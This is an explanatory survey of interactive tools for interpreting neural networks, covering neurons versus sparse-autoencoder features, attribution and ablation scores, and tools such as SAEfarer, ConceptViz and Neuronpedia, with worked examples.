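# Interactive visual tools for interpreting neural networks: from attribution rankings to an analyst's summary

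## What the analyst sees and what has to be built

Interactive visual tools for interpreting neural networks are programs that list a trained model's internal parts, show what each one responds to, and let a person sort and label them. Engineers use them to find out why a model makes a particular mistake, and researchers use them to learn what a model has learned from its training data. Most of the tools belong to visual analytics, the field that uses computation and interactive graphics to support human reasoning. A trained network has thousands to millions of internal parts, so no one inspects them all. The analyst, the person using the tool, works from a ranked list and some evidence about each item, and has to turn these into a short summary of how the model represents its input.

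### Layers, units and activations

A neural network computes in stages called layers. The first layer holds the input. Each later layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies them by weights fixed during training, usually applies a simple rule such as turning negative results into zero, and outputs the new numbers. The last layer gives the answer, and the layers between the first and last are called hidden layers. A unit is any internal part that a tool can rank and show. Its activation is the number it outputs for a given input, and the pattern of activations is the network's representation of that input.

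InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet, is an image classifier that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. *Summit* (Hohman, Park and colleagues, 2019), a system for summarising whole classes, treats nine of InceptionV1's layers as the main ones. Suppose the network is given a photograph of a Labrador retriever. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues, 2018) describes each layer's response as a cube of numbers. Two dimensions of the cube are positions in the photograph, and the third is the channels. A channel is one learned filter that the network applies at every position, so a floppy-ear channel responds to floppy ears wherever they appear. A neuron is a single cell of the cube, which is one filter at one position. One layer can have hundreds of channels and tens of thousands of neurons.

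The second case is Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. For each token, it carries a list of numbers from layer to layer, and each layer adds to those numbers. The experiments in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) use the list after layer 12, which has 2,304 entries. In language models, "neuron" refers only to a hidden unit in the multilayer perceptron (MLP), the part of each layer that processes each token's list separately.

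### Why a single neuron can be hard to read

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to things with no obvious connection. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. An analyst who finds a polysemantic neuron at the top of a ranking still doesn't know which of its meanings mattered.

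The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition. A network may need to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it gives each concept its own combination of neurons. This can work because few concepts are present in any one input. Bricken and colleagues also show that a neuron can end up polysemantic without superposition. In a simple example, a model has one on/off neuron and faces four equally common situations, each followed by a different word. If the neuron fires only in the first situation, the model predicts that word perfectly and guesses among three words the rest of the time, for an average error of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires in the first two, the model always guesses between two words, and the error is ln 2, about 0.69. Training lowers the error, so it favours the polysemantic neuron.

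Researchers now dispute how common the problem is in current models. In October 2026 Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the classic evidence for superposition. Cammarata counts each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate cases, and estimates that roughly 90% of these cases in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. The estimate depends on the cut-off for weak activations and on what counts as one job. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) gave a judge model written descriptions of neurons, and it could distinguish passages on which a neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. They grant that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

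Part of the disagreement comes from what people measure. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what a neuron adds to the output instead of what makes it fire. One neuron they describe fires for both a password-cracking tool and the author of the fourth Gospel, which seem unrelated, but it pushes the model towards "John" both times. In their samples, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of cases or fewer. So the older view that neurons are mostly unreadable looks too strong. But they note that few current tools work with neurons, and most work with learned features or other directions in the network's activity.

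### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

A feature is a direction in a network's activity that ideally stands for one concept. The standard way to find features is to train a second network, a sparse autoencoder (SAE), on the activations of the first, which stays frozen. Write *x* for the list of activations at one layer, 2,304 numbers in the Gemma case. The SAE's first half, the encoder, computes

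$$z = f(Wx + b)$$

where *W* is a table of learned weights, *b* is a list of learned offsets, and *f* is usually the rule that turns negative numbers into zero. Each entry of *z* is the activation of one feature. The list *z* is much longer than *x*: Hussein, Raval and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders*, display a map of 16,384 features from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's collection of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models. The second half, the decoder, tries to rebuild the original:

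$$\hat{x} = W_d z + b_d$$

Each column of *W*<sub>d</sub> is the direction of one feature. Training then looks for weights that make the following total small:

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$$

The first term is the rebuilding error. The second is the sparsity constraint, a charge on total feature activity at a price λ.

An example with two neurons and three features shows what the penalty does. Suppose the feature directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and the neurons output (3, 4). The first two features can rebuild this output exactly with activations of 3 and 4, for a penalty of 7λ. The third can do it alone with an activation of 5, for a penalty of 5λ, so the penalty favours the single feature. Without the penalty, a longer list of feature activations could rebuild the shorter list of neuron outputs in infinitely many ways, and there would be no reason to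 prefer one that a person can read.

The formula has no term for concepts. Researchers hope that each feature will stand for one, and check afterwards whether it does. They also choose the number of features. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on a layer of 512 neurons, and studied a version with 4,096 most closely. A transcoder is similar to an SAE, but it uses sparse features to reproduce a layer's output from its input.

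Once they have features, researchers usually generate an automated description of each one by collecting the passages that activate it most and asking a language model what they share. They can also steer the model, raising or lowering a feature's activation to see how the output changes. For example, Hussein and colleagues raise a "cats" feature, run the altered list of activations through the decoder and put the result back into the model.

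### What attribution adds

A strongly active unit may have little to do with the answer. An attribution score estimates how much a unit contributed to an output or to another unit. Olah and colleagues use a simple version, the unit's activation multiplied by the rate at which the output rises when that activation rises:

$$\text{attribution}_i = a_i \times \frac{\partial y}{\partial a_i}$$

The same arithmetic applied to an input image gives a saliency map, a heatmap of the pixels that most affected the classification. Olah and colleagues object that a single pixel means little apart from its neighbours, and that changing the brightness alters the pixel but not what the picture shows. Attribution to a hidden channel lets the analyst ask whether the floppy ear, rather than a brown dot, mattered to "Labrador retriever". With text, attribution to the words of "the bank raised its" might single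 out "bank", but only attribution to internal units could show whether the word had its effect through a feature for lending or one for rivers. Prompt attribution graphs show such influences for a single answer.

The score is a linear approximation of a nonlinear network. Olah and colleagues acknowledge that interactions between units can make it unreliable. They trust it most between neighbouring layers, where the mapping is close to linear, and less when it is computed all the way back to the pixels.

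### Five steps on a small example

The analyst ranks the units, inspects those near the top, groups and names them, tests the resulting explanation, and uses it. Suppose a small classifier labels a photograph "lighthouse", and one of its middle layers has six channels.

| Images that activate the channel most | Activation | Effect on "lighthouse" per unit of activation | Attribution score |
|---|---|---|---|
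| White towers | 4.0 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| Red and white stripes | 6.0 | 0.20 | 1.20 |
| Sea horizons | 1.0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Surf | 3.0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Cloudy skies | 8.0 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Brick chimneys | 2.0 | −0.40 | −0.80 |

The tool ranks the channels by attribution, and the analyst opens the top four. For each channel, the screen shows photographs that activate it strongly, perhaps next to a feature visualisation, which is an artificial image optimised to activate the channel. The analyst groups the first two channels as "striped tower" and the next two as "sea", and writes in the summary that the network recognises this lighthouse as a striped tower beside the sea.

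So far, the summary is plausible but untested. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that common methods, including SAEs and attribution to the input, can produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The analyst therefore needs to test the summary for faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches what the network computes. One test is to set both sea channels to zero. If the scores are right, "lighthouse" should drop by 1.65. A drop near that size would support the sea part of the summary, at least for this photograph. A drop of 0.2 would mean that later layers made up the loss or that the estimate was wrong. If the summary passes, the analyst can use it, for instance by collecting photographs of inland lighthouses to see whether the classifier fails on them.

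Most of this depended on choices that the ranking did not determine. Someone had to choose the score, and sorting by activation would have put cloudy skies first. Someone had to decide what to do with negative scores, since brick chimneys count against "lighthouse" more strongly than surf counts for it, yet they sit at the bottom of the list. Someone also chose to stop after four channels and to work from one photograph instead of a thousand. The channel names are uncertain too. "Sea" might really be "coast", or just a flat line with something white below it. Olah and colleagues warn that putting a unit into words loses detail even when the concept is familiar. For example, InceptionV1 has several floppy-ear detectors that differ in the droopiness and length of the ear.

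### From ActiVis to Neuronpedia

*ActiVis* (Kahng, Andrews and colleagues, 2017) presents a tool designed with more than 15 researchers, engineers and data scientists at Facebook. Its main view is a table in which each column is a neuron and each row is either one input or the average over a group of inputs, such as all questions about places. Darker cells mean stronger activation. Users can sort the columns by average activation for one class, then compare individual inputs with that pattern. The tool ran on Facebook's internal machine-learning platform, and its trial consisted of three hour-long sessions with no comparison group. This is thin evidence, but in one session a data scientist noticed neurons that never activated and decided to change the training settings. However, the columns did not show what each neuron represented. A year later Olah and colleagues paired each neuron with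 an image of what activates it, and ranked channels by attribution. They reduced the display to what they called "human scale" with non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates a large table of activations as a sum of a few patterns, so that units that are active together form one group. The groups fit only one image, so the program has to compute new ones for each image. Goodfire's *Painting with Concepts* later applied the same method to SAE features.

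For language models, the usual display became the feature dashboard, a page of evidence about one feature. Bricken and colleagues published browsable pages for the features of 90 SAEs, showing the text that activated each feature and the words it made more likely. Open-source programs such as *SAEDashboard* copied the design. Neuronpedia, a public website created by the engineer Johnny Lin, began by collecting explanations of neurons from volunteers and then, according to *Announcing Neuronpedia*, switched to hosting SAE dashboards. Visitors can try a feature on their own text, vote on its automated description and save the feature to a shared list, as described in Neuronpedia's *SAE Features*. The site now also offers steering and prompt attribution graphs. Neuronpedia's *Introduction* lists 8.6 million neurons from ten models, and its search page covers more than 50 million features and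 other directions. One feature on the site has the automated description "technical descriptions of user interfaces and their functionalities", but the words it promotes most are "typical" and "example". The description covers the text that activates the feature, while the word list covers its effect on what comes next, and the analyst has to decide which the name should reflect.

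## Choosing which units to rank and by what score

A ranking tool needs a set of units to rank and a score to sort them by. Researchers have argued mostly about the units, particularly whether to use learned features or plain neurons. The score matters just as much, because changing it can close the gap between neurons and features, and a badly chosen score can rank a feature with three errors above one with eighty.

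### The case for learned features

The argument for using features begins with the fact that neurons are hard to interpret. Bricken and colleagues held that the neuron, although it is the network's most natural unit of computation, is not a natural unit for human understanding. The evidence in 2023 supported them. Cammarata recounts that their rater scored neurons on a scale up to 14 and gave the median neuron 0, meaning the rater could form no hypothesis about it. A project Cammarata started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

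With good features, an analyst could explain what a layer did to one input by listing a few of them. Each listed feature would be active for a reason visible in the input and would push the output in a known direction. The layer's effect would be roughly the sum of those pushes, weighted by the activations. An analyst can't read a list of polysemantic neurons this way, because each neuron responds to several unrelated things.

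*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes several drawbacks of SAE features. An SAE reconstructs the network's activity imperfectly, and the part it misses goes into an error term that no one can interpret. Features also suffer from splitting, where several features share one concept, and absorption, where a general feature stays inactive when a more specific one activates instead. Splitting is a particular problem in a ranking because the features that share a concept also share the credit. If five features share the concept of sport, all five may rank below the single feature for a less important concept.

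### The case for plain neurons

Cammarata blames most of the difficulty in interpreting neurons on ordinary faults in old models, made worse by weak tools. In the original InceptionV1, almost none of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained the model with later improvements to its architecture, keeping its size and training data the same, and found 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also easy to interpret. The smaller ones had more general neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, while the larger ones had separate neurons for specific cars. Under superposition, a small network should represent unrelated things with the same neurons, so this is evidence against superposition, at least in this model. Even the neuron for cat faces and car fronts can be explained by a V shape that both have,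 according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026).

For language models, Cammarata's explanation is "recursive generalization", in which a neuron first detects one thing and comes to detect related things during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the trained neuron would call this mixture arbitrary.

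The argument against superposition doesn't settle whether neurons are readable, because a neuron can be polysemantic without superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* includes an example in which a network has enough neurons for every concept, but two neurons represent two concepts as (1, 1) and (1, −1), so each neuron responds to both. Readability therefore has to be measured directly. In Qwen3-32B, Cammarata classifies roughly 90% of cases as having one main job, about 7% as having two related jobs, and 2–4% as not yet understood.

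Shone and Dunlap tested two further objections to ranking neurons. One is that representations seem to change from layer to layer, which would stop an analyst from comparing neurons in early and late layers. They found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. The other is that a model spreads each fact over many neurons. They confirmed that it usually takes changes to many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but found that these neurons mostly stand for concepts related to the fact. An analyst can therefore expect to be able to interpret the neurons at the top of the list, but shouldn't expect any single one to hold the fact.

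Arora and colleagues compared neurons with SAE features in the language model Llama 3.1 8B, using a test of grammar. In one version, the model has to continue "The parents" with "are" and "The parent" with "is". They ranked the units on 300 such pairs, kept the top-ranked ones and set all the others to their average activation. They then measured how much of the model's preference for the correct verb remained on 40 new pairs. About 200 neurons preserved nearly all of it, which made neurons comparable to SAE features. Earlier comparisons had favored SAE features for two reasons. First, researchers had ranked the outputs of the MLP, where the network has already mixed its neurons together. Ranking the neurons themselves cut the number of units needed by a factor of about 100. Second, researchers had used a weaker attribution score, which accounted for the rest of the gap.

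### How far the neuron results reach

Goodfire's case rests partly on how few neurons a model needs at once. Tigges and colleagues set the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations to zero each time Qwen3.6-35B-A3B ran, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) allowed the same 2.9% rise in error and measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needed per token. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000 because the largest model has far more neurons.

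inneratom-ai also questions the original figure. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many blocks of neurons and also has one shared block that is always on. Tigges and colleagues left the shared block untouched. Once inneratom-ai counts it, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, more than twice the 7.8% in the headline result.

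The 286,000 neurons needed for one token and the 200 needed for a verb are for different tasks. The 200 account for a preference between two forms of one word, while the 286,000 keep the model's predictions on ordinary text almost as good as before. An analyst with a narrow question can hope for a short list of neurons, but a full account of a single token isn't yet short enough for a person to read.

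The choice of texts is another weak point. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that interpretability is supposed to help with behaviour nobody expected, so results on familiar text may not carry over to the cases that matter. testingthewaters calls for tests on gibberish, on prompts written to defeat safety training, and on patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself. Other researchers are less enthusiastic about the whole programme. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind finds the work interesting but doesn't think it significantly changes the big picture.

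### What the choice changes for the analyst

Neurons are already part of the model, so the analyst can start at once, there is no error term, and everyone who studies the model has the same list. But the analyst has to read more about each neuron. A neuron can have one role when its activation is positive and another when it is negative, so the display should show both ends of its activation range. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their influence when their activation is above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd, which suggests showing the extremes first. The analyst also needs to see what the neuron adds to the output. For example, the automated description of the "John" neuron covers the text that makes it fire but does not mention John.

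Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, used neurons chosen on both kinds of evidence to detect harmful text. The neurons generally outperformed keyword and similarity search but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. When used for steering, they worked about as well as trained methods.

To rank features, the analyst needs an SAE for that particular model and layer, and the list depends on how many features the SAE's makers chose. The analyst then gets a short list for each token and ready-made dashboards. Neurons now look like a sensible default when nobody has trained an SAE for the model. When a good SAE exists, features are still more convenient, mostly because the tools are built around them.

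### What each score measures

The activation of unit *i* on input *x* is *a<sub>i</sub>*(*x*), and the output of interest, such as the model's score for "Business", is *y*(*x*). The dataset has *N* inputs, and unit *i* is active on *N<sub>i</sub>* of them.

| Score | Formula | What the analyst can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Mean activation | $\frac{1}{N}\sum_x a_i(x)$ | How strongly the unit responds to these inputs |
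| Activation rate | $N_i / N$ | How often the unit responds |
| Activation times gradient | $a_i \cdot \partial y / \partial a_i$ | Roughly how much the unit contributed to the output |
| Effect of removal | $y(x) - y(x \text{ with } a_i = c)$ | How far the output moves when a constant *c* replaces the activation |
| Association with errors | $N_i^{\text{wrong}} / N_i$ | How often the model is wrong when the unit is active |

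**Activation.** Mean activation and activation rate take little compute, because the tool only has to run the model and record its activations. These scores describe the input better than they explain the model's answer. A unit that responds to full stops is active on nearly every article, so it would come near the top of a ranking by activation rate, whatever the model was doing. Comparing each unit's mean on one class with its mean on everything else removes most units of this kind, but doesn't show whether the model used the remaining ones.

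**Activation times gradient.** Multiplying the whole activation by the gradient, the output's rate of change, assumes that this rate stays the same all the way down to zero. An invented example shows what happens when it doesn't. Suppose two units add up to the output, which has a ceiling of 4:

$$y = \min(4,\ a_1 + a_2)$$

If *a*<sub>1</sub> is 6 and *a*<sub>2</sub> is 0, the output is at its ceiling, so a slight change in *a*<sub>1</sub> makes no difference and the gradient is zero. This is called saturation, and it gives *a*<sub>1</sub> a score of zero even though setting *a*<sub>1</sub> to zero would take the output from 4 to 0. Gradients also vanish when a sum is well below zero, because many networks turn negative sums into zero. A unit that keeps the sum that low gets a score of zero, even if removing it would switch the next unit on.

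Integrated gradients is a common remedy. It averages the gradient over *n* steps between zero and the actual activation:

$$\text{IG}_i = a_i \cdot \frac{1}{n} \sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{\partial y}{\partial a_i} \text{ at } \frac{k}{n} a_i$$

With ten steps in the example, *a*<sub>1</sub> takes the values 0.6, 1.2 and so on up to 6. The gradient is 1 for the first six steps and 0 for the last four, so the score is 6 × 0.6 = 3.6, close to the true effect of 4. This requires ten backward passes through the network, each computing gradients from the output back, while the simple score requires only one. The results can also be noisy in deep models.

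Arora and colleagues switched to RelP, which needs a single backward pass. It replaces each nonlinear step with a linear one that gives the same result on the current input. For example, where the network multiplies *x* by a factor that depends on *x*, RelP treats the factor as a fixed number. It also halves the gradient wherever the network multiplies two of its own signals together, so that the total credit stays the same from layer to layer. RelP beat integrated gradients in almost all their comparisons. Switching to it made neurons perform as well as features, so part of the earlier case against neurons was due to a flaw in the scoring method.

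They also scored units on pairs of inputs, replacing the activation with the difference between the unit's activations on the two inputs, here "The parents" and "The parent". A unit that responds equally to both scores zero, which is right if the question is why the model wrote "are" instead of "is". With a single input, the same unit might rank high because it helps produce verbs in general.

**Effect of removal.** Removing a unit, which researchers call ablation, measures the actual change in the output instead of relying on a linear approximation. It can still miss units that compensate for each other. In the example with the ceiling, let both activations be 5. Removing either unit leaves the output at 4, so both get a score of zero, yet removing both takes it to 0. Integrated gradients fails in the same way if it varies one unit at a time. Making a model get a fact wrong usually requires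 changing many neurons, so an analyst who removes them one by one may wrongly conclude that none of them matters.

The result also depends on the constant *c*. Zero is the simplest choice, but it may put the network in a state that it never reaches on real inputs, and some of the damage then comes from that unusual state. The unit's average activation is safer, but for a unit that always outputs 5, this replacement changes nothing, even if later layers depend on the unit.

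Removal is also slow. Removing each of 6,144 features in turn on 1,000 articles takes more than six million runs, whereas a gradient score takes one forward and one backward pass per article. A reasonable compromise is to rank the units by gradient and then remove only those near the top, individually and together.

### Ranking features by predictions and errors in SAEfarer

Contribution and removal scores explain a particular output, but an engineer with a classifier often has a vaguer question, such as what its mistakes have in common. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) presents SAEfarer, a tool for such questions that ranks features by how the model performs on the texts that activate them.

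Their main example is a model that sorts AG News articles into World, Sports, Business and Sci/Tech. At the layer they study, the model represents each token with 768 numbers. Their SAE turns these into 6,144 features, of which exactly 8 are active per token. This type of SAE keeps the 8 largest activations and sets the rest to zero, rather than penalizing activity. An article counts as activating a feature if at least one of its tokens does, so an article of 40 tokens can activate up to 320 features.

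For each feature, SAEfarer takes the articles that activate it and builds a confusion matrix, a table that compares the model's predictions with the true labels. Here is an invented one for a feature B that is active on 400 articles:

| True label | Predicted World | Predicted Sports | Predicted Business | Predicted Sci/Tech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 20 | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| Sports | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
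| Business | 4 | 0 | 150 | 10 |
| Sci/Tech | 4 | 0 | 54 | 146 |

The user picks a predicted label and a true label, and SAEfarer sorts all the features by the percentage of their articles with that pair of labels. With "Business" as the prediction and "Sci/Tech" as the truth, feature B scores 54 out of 400, or 13.5%. The menus also offer two wildcards, "Any" for every class and "Different" for every class except the one in the other menu.

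| Predicted label | True label | Articles counted | Score of feature B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business | Any | All that the model calls Business | 52.5% |
| Any | Sci/Tech | All that are in fact Sci/Tech | 51% |
| Business | Different | Those that the model wrongly calls Business | 15% |
| Different | Sci/Tech | Sci/Tech articles that the model gets wrong | 14.5% |
| Any | Different | All errors | 20% |

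These percentages are easy to misread because the denominator is always the full 400 articles. When feature B is active in a Sci/Tech article, the model mistakes the article for Business about 26% of the time (54 out of 204). The score is 13.5% because it divides those 54 errors by all 400 articles. A feature that rarely appears in Sci/Tech articles will get a low score for this error even if the model makes it on every one of them.

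SAEfarer runs inside a Jupyter notebook, a document that mixes code with its results, and has three tabs. The Overview tab shows the classifier's overall confusion matrix and a histogram of activation rates. The Feature Table tab has controls for ranking and filtering features, and lists each one with its error rate, activation rate, small charts and strongest example. A button in each row opens the Feature Detail tab, where the user can read more examples and type in new text to see whether it activates the feature. This tab also groups the articles by activation strength and shows the average probability the model assigns to each class in each group. For example, one feature in the AG News model responds to sports statistics, and the model assigns a high probability to Sports at every activation strength.

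The ranking treats a weak activation the same as a strong one, and the strength chart partly makes up for this. Kerrigan and colleagues describe a feature whose strongest activations concern nuclear weapons, while its weaker ones concern international conflict in general. Another feature responds strongly to the Space Shuttle and weakly to a passage in which someone is "shuttled" away from neglect. If most of a feature's errors come from weak activations like these, its name will suggest the wrong cause to the analyst.

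### Why the highest percentage can mislead

Suppose the model errs on 6% of 10,000 articles (all the numbers here are invented). For each feature, the expected number of errors is 6% of the articles on which it is active. Feature B is the one from the confusion matrix.

| Feature | Active on | Activation rate | Errors | Error rate | Errors above expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0.04% | 3 | 75% | 2.76 |
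| C | 30 | 0.3% | 12 | 40% | 10.2 |
| B | 400 | 4% | 80 | 20% | 56 |
| D | 9,000 | 90% | 567 | 6.3% | 27 |

Ranking by percentage puts A first, but A has fewer than three errors beyond what its four articles would normally produce, while B has 56 more than expected. Luck alone could explain A. The chance that at least three of four random articles are errors is about 0.08%, so if all 6,144 features were active on four random articles each, about five of them would do as badly as A. Luck can't plausibly explain B, because 400 random articles would have about 24 errors, and B's 80 is nearly twelve standard deviations above that.

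Hiding every feature with an activation rate below 0.1% removes A from the ranking and puts C first. Raising the minimum to 1% also removes C and puts B first. The higher minimum is better for an analyst who wants to remove as many errors as possible, but it is a bad choice for one looking for rare but serious failures, because C may be a real fault that affects a narrow topic.

Sorting by errors above the expected number would put B first without any filter. It would also put D above C, although the error rate when D is active barely differs from the model's usual 6%. A very common feature can have many extra errors but provide little information about where they come from. It seems best to sort by percentage with a low minimum, show the number of extra errors alongside it, and read the examples before trusting either number.

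Even feature B may not cause the errors. Kerrigan and colleagues acknowledge that their rankings show only correlation. Suppose B responds to the names of software companies. Articles about these companies often sit on the border between Business and Sci/Tech, so the model might confuse the two categories whether or not it used the names. Some of the true labels may also be wrong. Users in a small pilot evaluation asked to see whole articles because they couldn't check the labels from short extracts. To test whether B matters, the analyst has to remove it on those 400 articles and count the errors again. If there are still about 80, B marks a difficult group of articles, and the cause lies elsewhere in the model or in the labels.

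## Starting from a concept instead of a ranking

A ranking starts from something the model did, such as one answer or a batch of errors. Sometimes an analyst has only a concept to start from. For example, an auditor might want to know whether a model has a feature for flattery before seeing it flatter anyone. The auditor names the concept, and the tool searches for units that may encode it.

*ConceptViz* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that lets a user type in a concept, find a feature that may match it, and test that feature. The demonstration uses Gemma-2-2B, with one SAE of 16,384 features for each of the model's 26 layers, so there are about 426,000 features to search.

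### From a word to a layer

ConceptViz searches the features' automated descriptions, which GPT-4o-mini wrote for Neuronpedia. An embedding model turns each description into a list of 3,072 numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It does the same with the analyst's query. The tool then compares the query *q* with each description *d* by cosine similarity:

$$s(q, d) = \frac{q \cdot d}{\lVert q \rVert \, \lVert d \rVert}$$

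The score is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and near 0 when they have little in common.

A single word can be too ambiguous to make a good query. "Interest", for example, could mean a hobby, attention or the price of a loan. GPT-4o therefore suggests a more specific wording, and the analyst can use a chart of the 2,000 highest scores to see whether the new wording matches more descriptions.

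Next the analyst chooses a layer. The tool takes the 10, 100 and 1,000 best matches across the whole model and counts how many come from each layer. It ranks the layers on each count and averages the three ranks. Here is an invented example with three layers:

| Layer | Among the best 10 | Among the best 100 | Among the best 1,000 | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 (1st) | 30 (2nd) | 280 (3rd) | 2.00 |
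| 11 | 4 (2nd) | 45 (1st) | 340 (2nd) | 1.67 |
| 20 | 1 (3rd) | 25 (3rd) | 380 (1st) | 2.33 |

Layer 11 ranks first by average, although layer 4 has more of the closest matches. Averaging keeps a few chance matches from deciding the result, but it also favours a layer with many loosely related features over one with a single excellent feature. An analyst who wants one good feature should therefore also check the count of closest matches.

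### The map and the matrix

ConceptViz maps all 16,384 features in the chosen layer using UMAP, which places points in two dimensions while trying to keep similar points together. Features sit close together if GPT-4o-mini described them in similar terms, whether or not the network uses them in similar ways. A red pin marks the query, and the best matches are blue. The tool also groups the features into 10, 30 or 90 clusters, depending on how far the analyst has zoomed in, and labels each cluster with words that are common in its descriptions and rare elsewhere.

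Clicking on a feature opens its details, including the words it makes more and less likely. The most useful part is a matrix that compares the feature's behaviour with its description. Each point is a sampled passage, placed vertically by its rank on the feature's strongest activation in it and horizontally by its rank on similarity to the description. If the description is good, the passages that activate the feature most should also fit the description best, so the points should lie near the diagonal.

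Suppose a feature has the description "references to plants" (the passages and numbers are invented):

| Passage | Activation | Rank by activation | Similarity to description | Rank by similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She planted tomatoes by the fence | 42 | 1 | 0.55 | 1 |
| The plant closed and 400 welders lost their jobs | 38 | 2 | 0.18 | 5 |
| The plants need water twice a week | 35 | 3 | 0.52 | 2 |
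| They repaired the old greenhouse | 6 | 4 | 0.40 | 4 |
| Moss and ferns covered the rocks | 2 | 5 | 0.47 | 3 |
| The train was late again | 0 | 6 | 0.08 | 6 |

The welders are far off the diagonal, with high activation and low similarity. They indicate that the description leaves out something that activates the feature. The moss is off the diagonal in the other direction, though less so, which suggests that the description is also too broad. Together, these examples hint that the feature responds to the word "plant" more than to vegetation.

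A point off the diagonal is only a reason to read the passage. The similarity score covers the whole passage, while a feature may respond to just one word. A feature for semicolons could have a perfect description and still look bad in the matrix, because the passages it responds to contain semicolons but are not about them.

### The plant that was a factory

Li and colleagues had two experts try the tool, and one began with the query "plant". The suggested rewording, "words related to plant and its associations with cultivation, agriculture", matched more descriptions. The strongest matches were in the early layers, and the expert chose layer 4. On the map, the expert zoomed in from a broad scientific region to an environmental cluster and found feature 983, described as "references to plants and plant-related topics".

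The evidence was consistent at first, and the words connected with the feature were "plant", "plants" and "planted". But one point in the matrix had high activation and low similarity, and when the expert opened the passage, "plant" meant a factory. The expert concluded that the feature mainly recognises the word and associates it with botany.

Two further views let the analyst test such an idea. In the first, the expert typed in new text containing "plant" and saw the feature activate on it. In the second, the expert steered the model while it continued the sentence "I walked into the most beautiful garden in the world and wanted". Raising the feature brought in more botanical words, and lowering it moved the text towards surroundings and feelings. This supports the botanical half of the conclusion, but text about a garden is unlikely to mention factories, so a sentence about a car company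 would have been a harder test.

The suggested rewording moved the search away from the fault by adding cultivation and agriculture, which made factories less likely to appear. The expert found one only because the matrix used real activations. The case is good evidence for the matrix but offers little support for searching by description.

The second expert's case depended less on descriptions. A search for "superhero" led to feature 6610 in layer 11, which responded strongly to superhero names. The expert then selected "Superman" and "Batman" in a test sentence and searched for other features that were active on those words. Because this search uses activations, it can find a feature whatever its description says. It returned feature 12945, which responded to unrelated things, and feature 9638, which lay close to 6610 on the map. Feature 9638 responded to *Harry Potter* but not to Hercules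 or Sun Wukong, the Monkey King of Chinese legend. The expert decided that 9638 stands for characters from entertainment franchises and 6610 for heroes in general. The result for 9638 is convincing. But the tests of 6610 that Li and colleagues describe used superheroes, who are also franchise characters, so the claim that it stands for heroes in general needs a test on Hercules too.

### Showing the map in levels, or showing less of it

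A map with thousands of points is hard to read because the points overlap. Two later tools deal with this in opposite ways.

*Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (Marcílio-Jr and Eler, 2026) introduces Concept Explorer, which keeps all the features but spreads them over several levels. Marcílio-Jr and Eler object that search by query is local, because the analyst sees what surrounds the query but gets little sense of the whole. Their method, HUMAP, first links features that have similar descriptions. It then simulates random walks that are more likely to follow stronger links, and the features visited most become landmarks. The next level up shows only the landmarks, and repeating the procedure gives an even coarser level. Each landmark has a region of influence, the group of features it represents on the level below. An analyst can select a few landmarks and redraw only their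 regions in more detail, label a region, or merge regions that belong together.

Marcílio-Jr and Eler tried this on 36,864 features from a late layer of SmolLM2, a small open language model. One landmark in an area of symbols and markers represented 20 features, and redrawing its region separated programming symbols, placeholder markers and list separators. In a cluster of punctuation features, most of which respond to the ends of sentences, they found a rare one for dashes and list markers, a concept an analyst would be unlikely to enter as a query.

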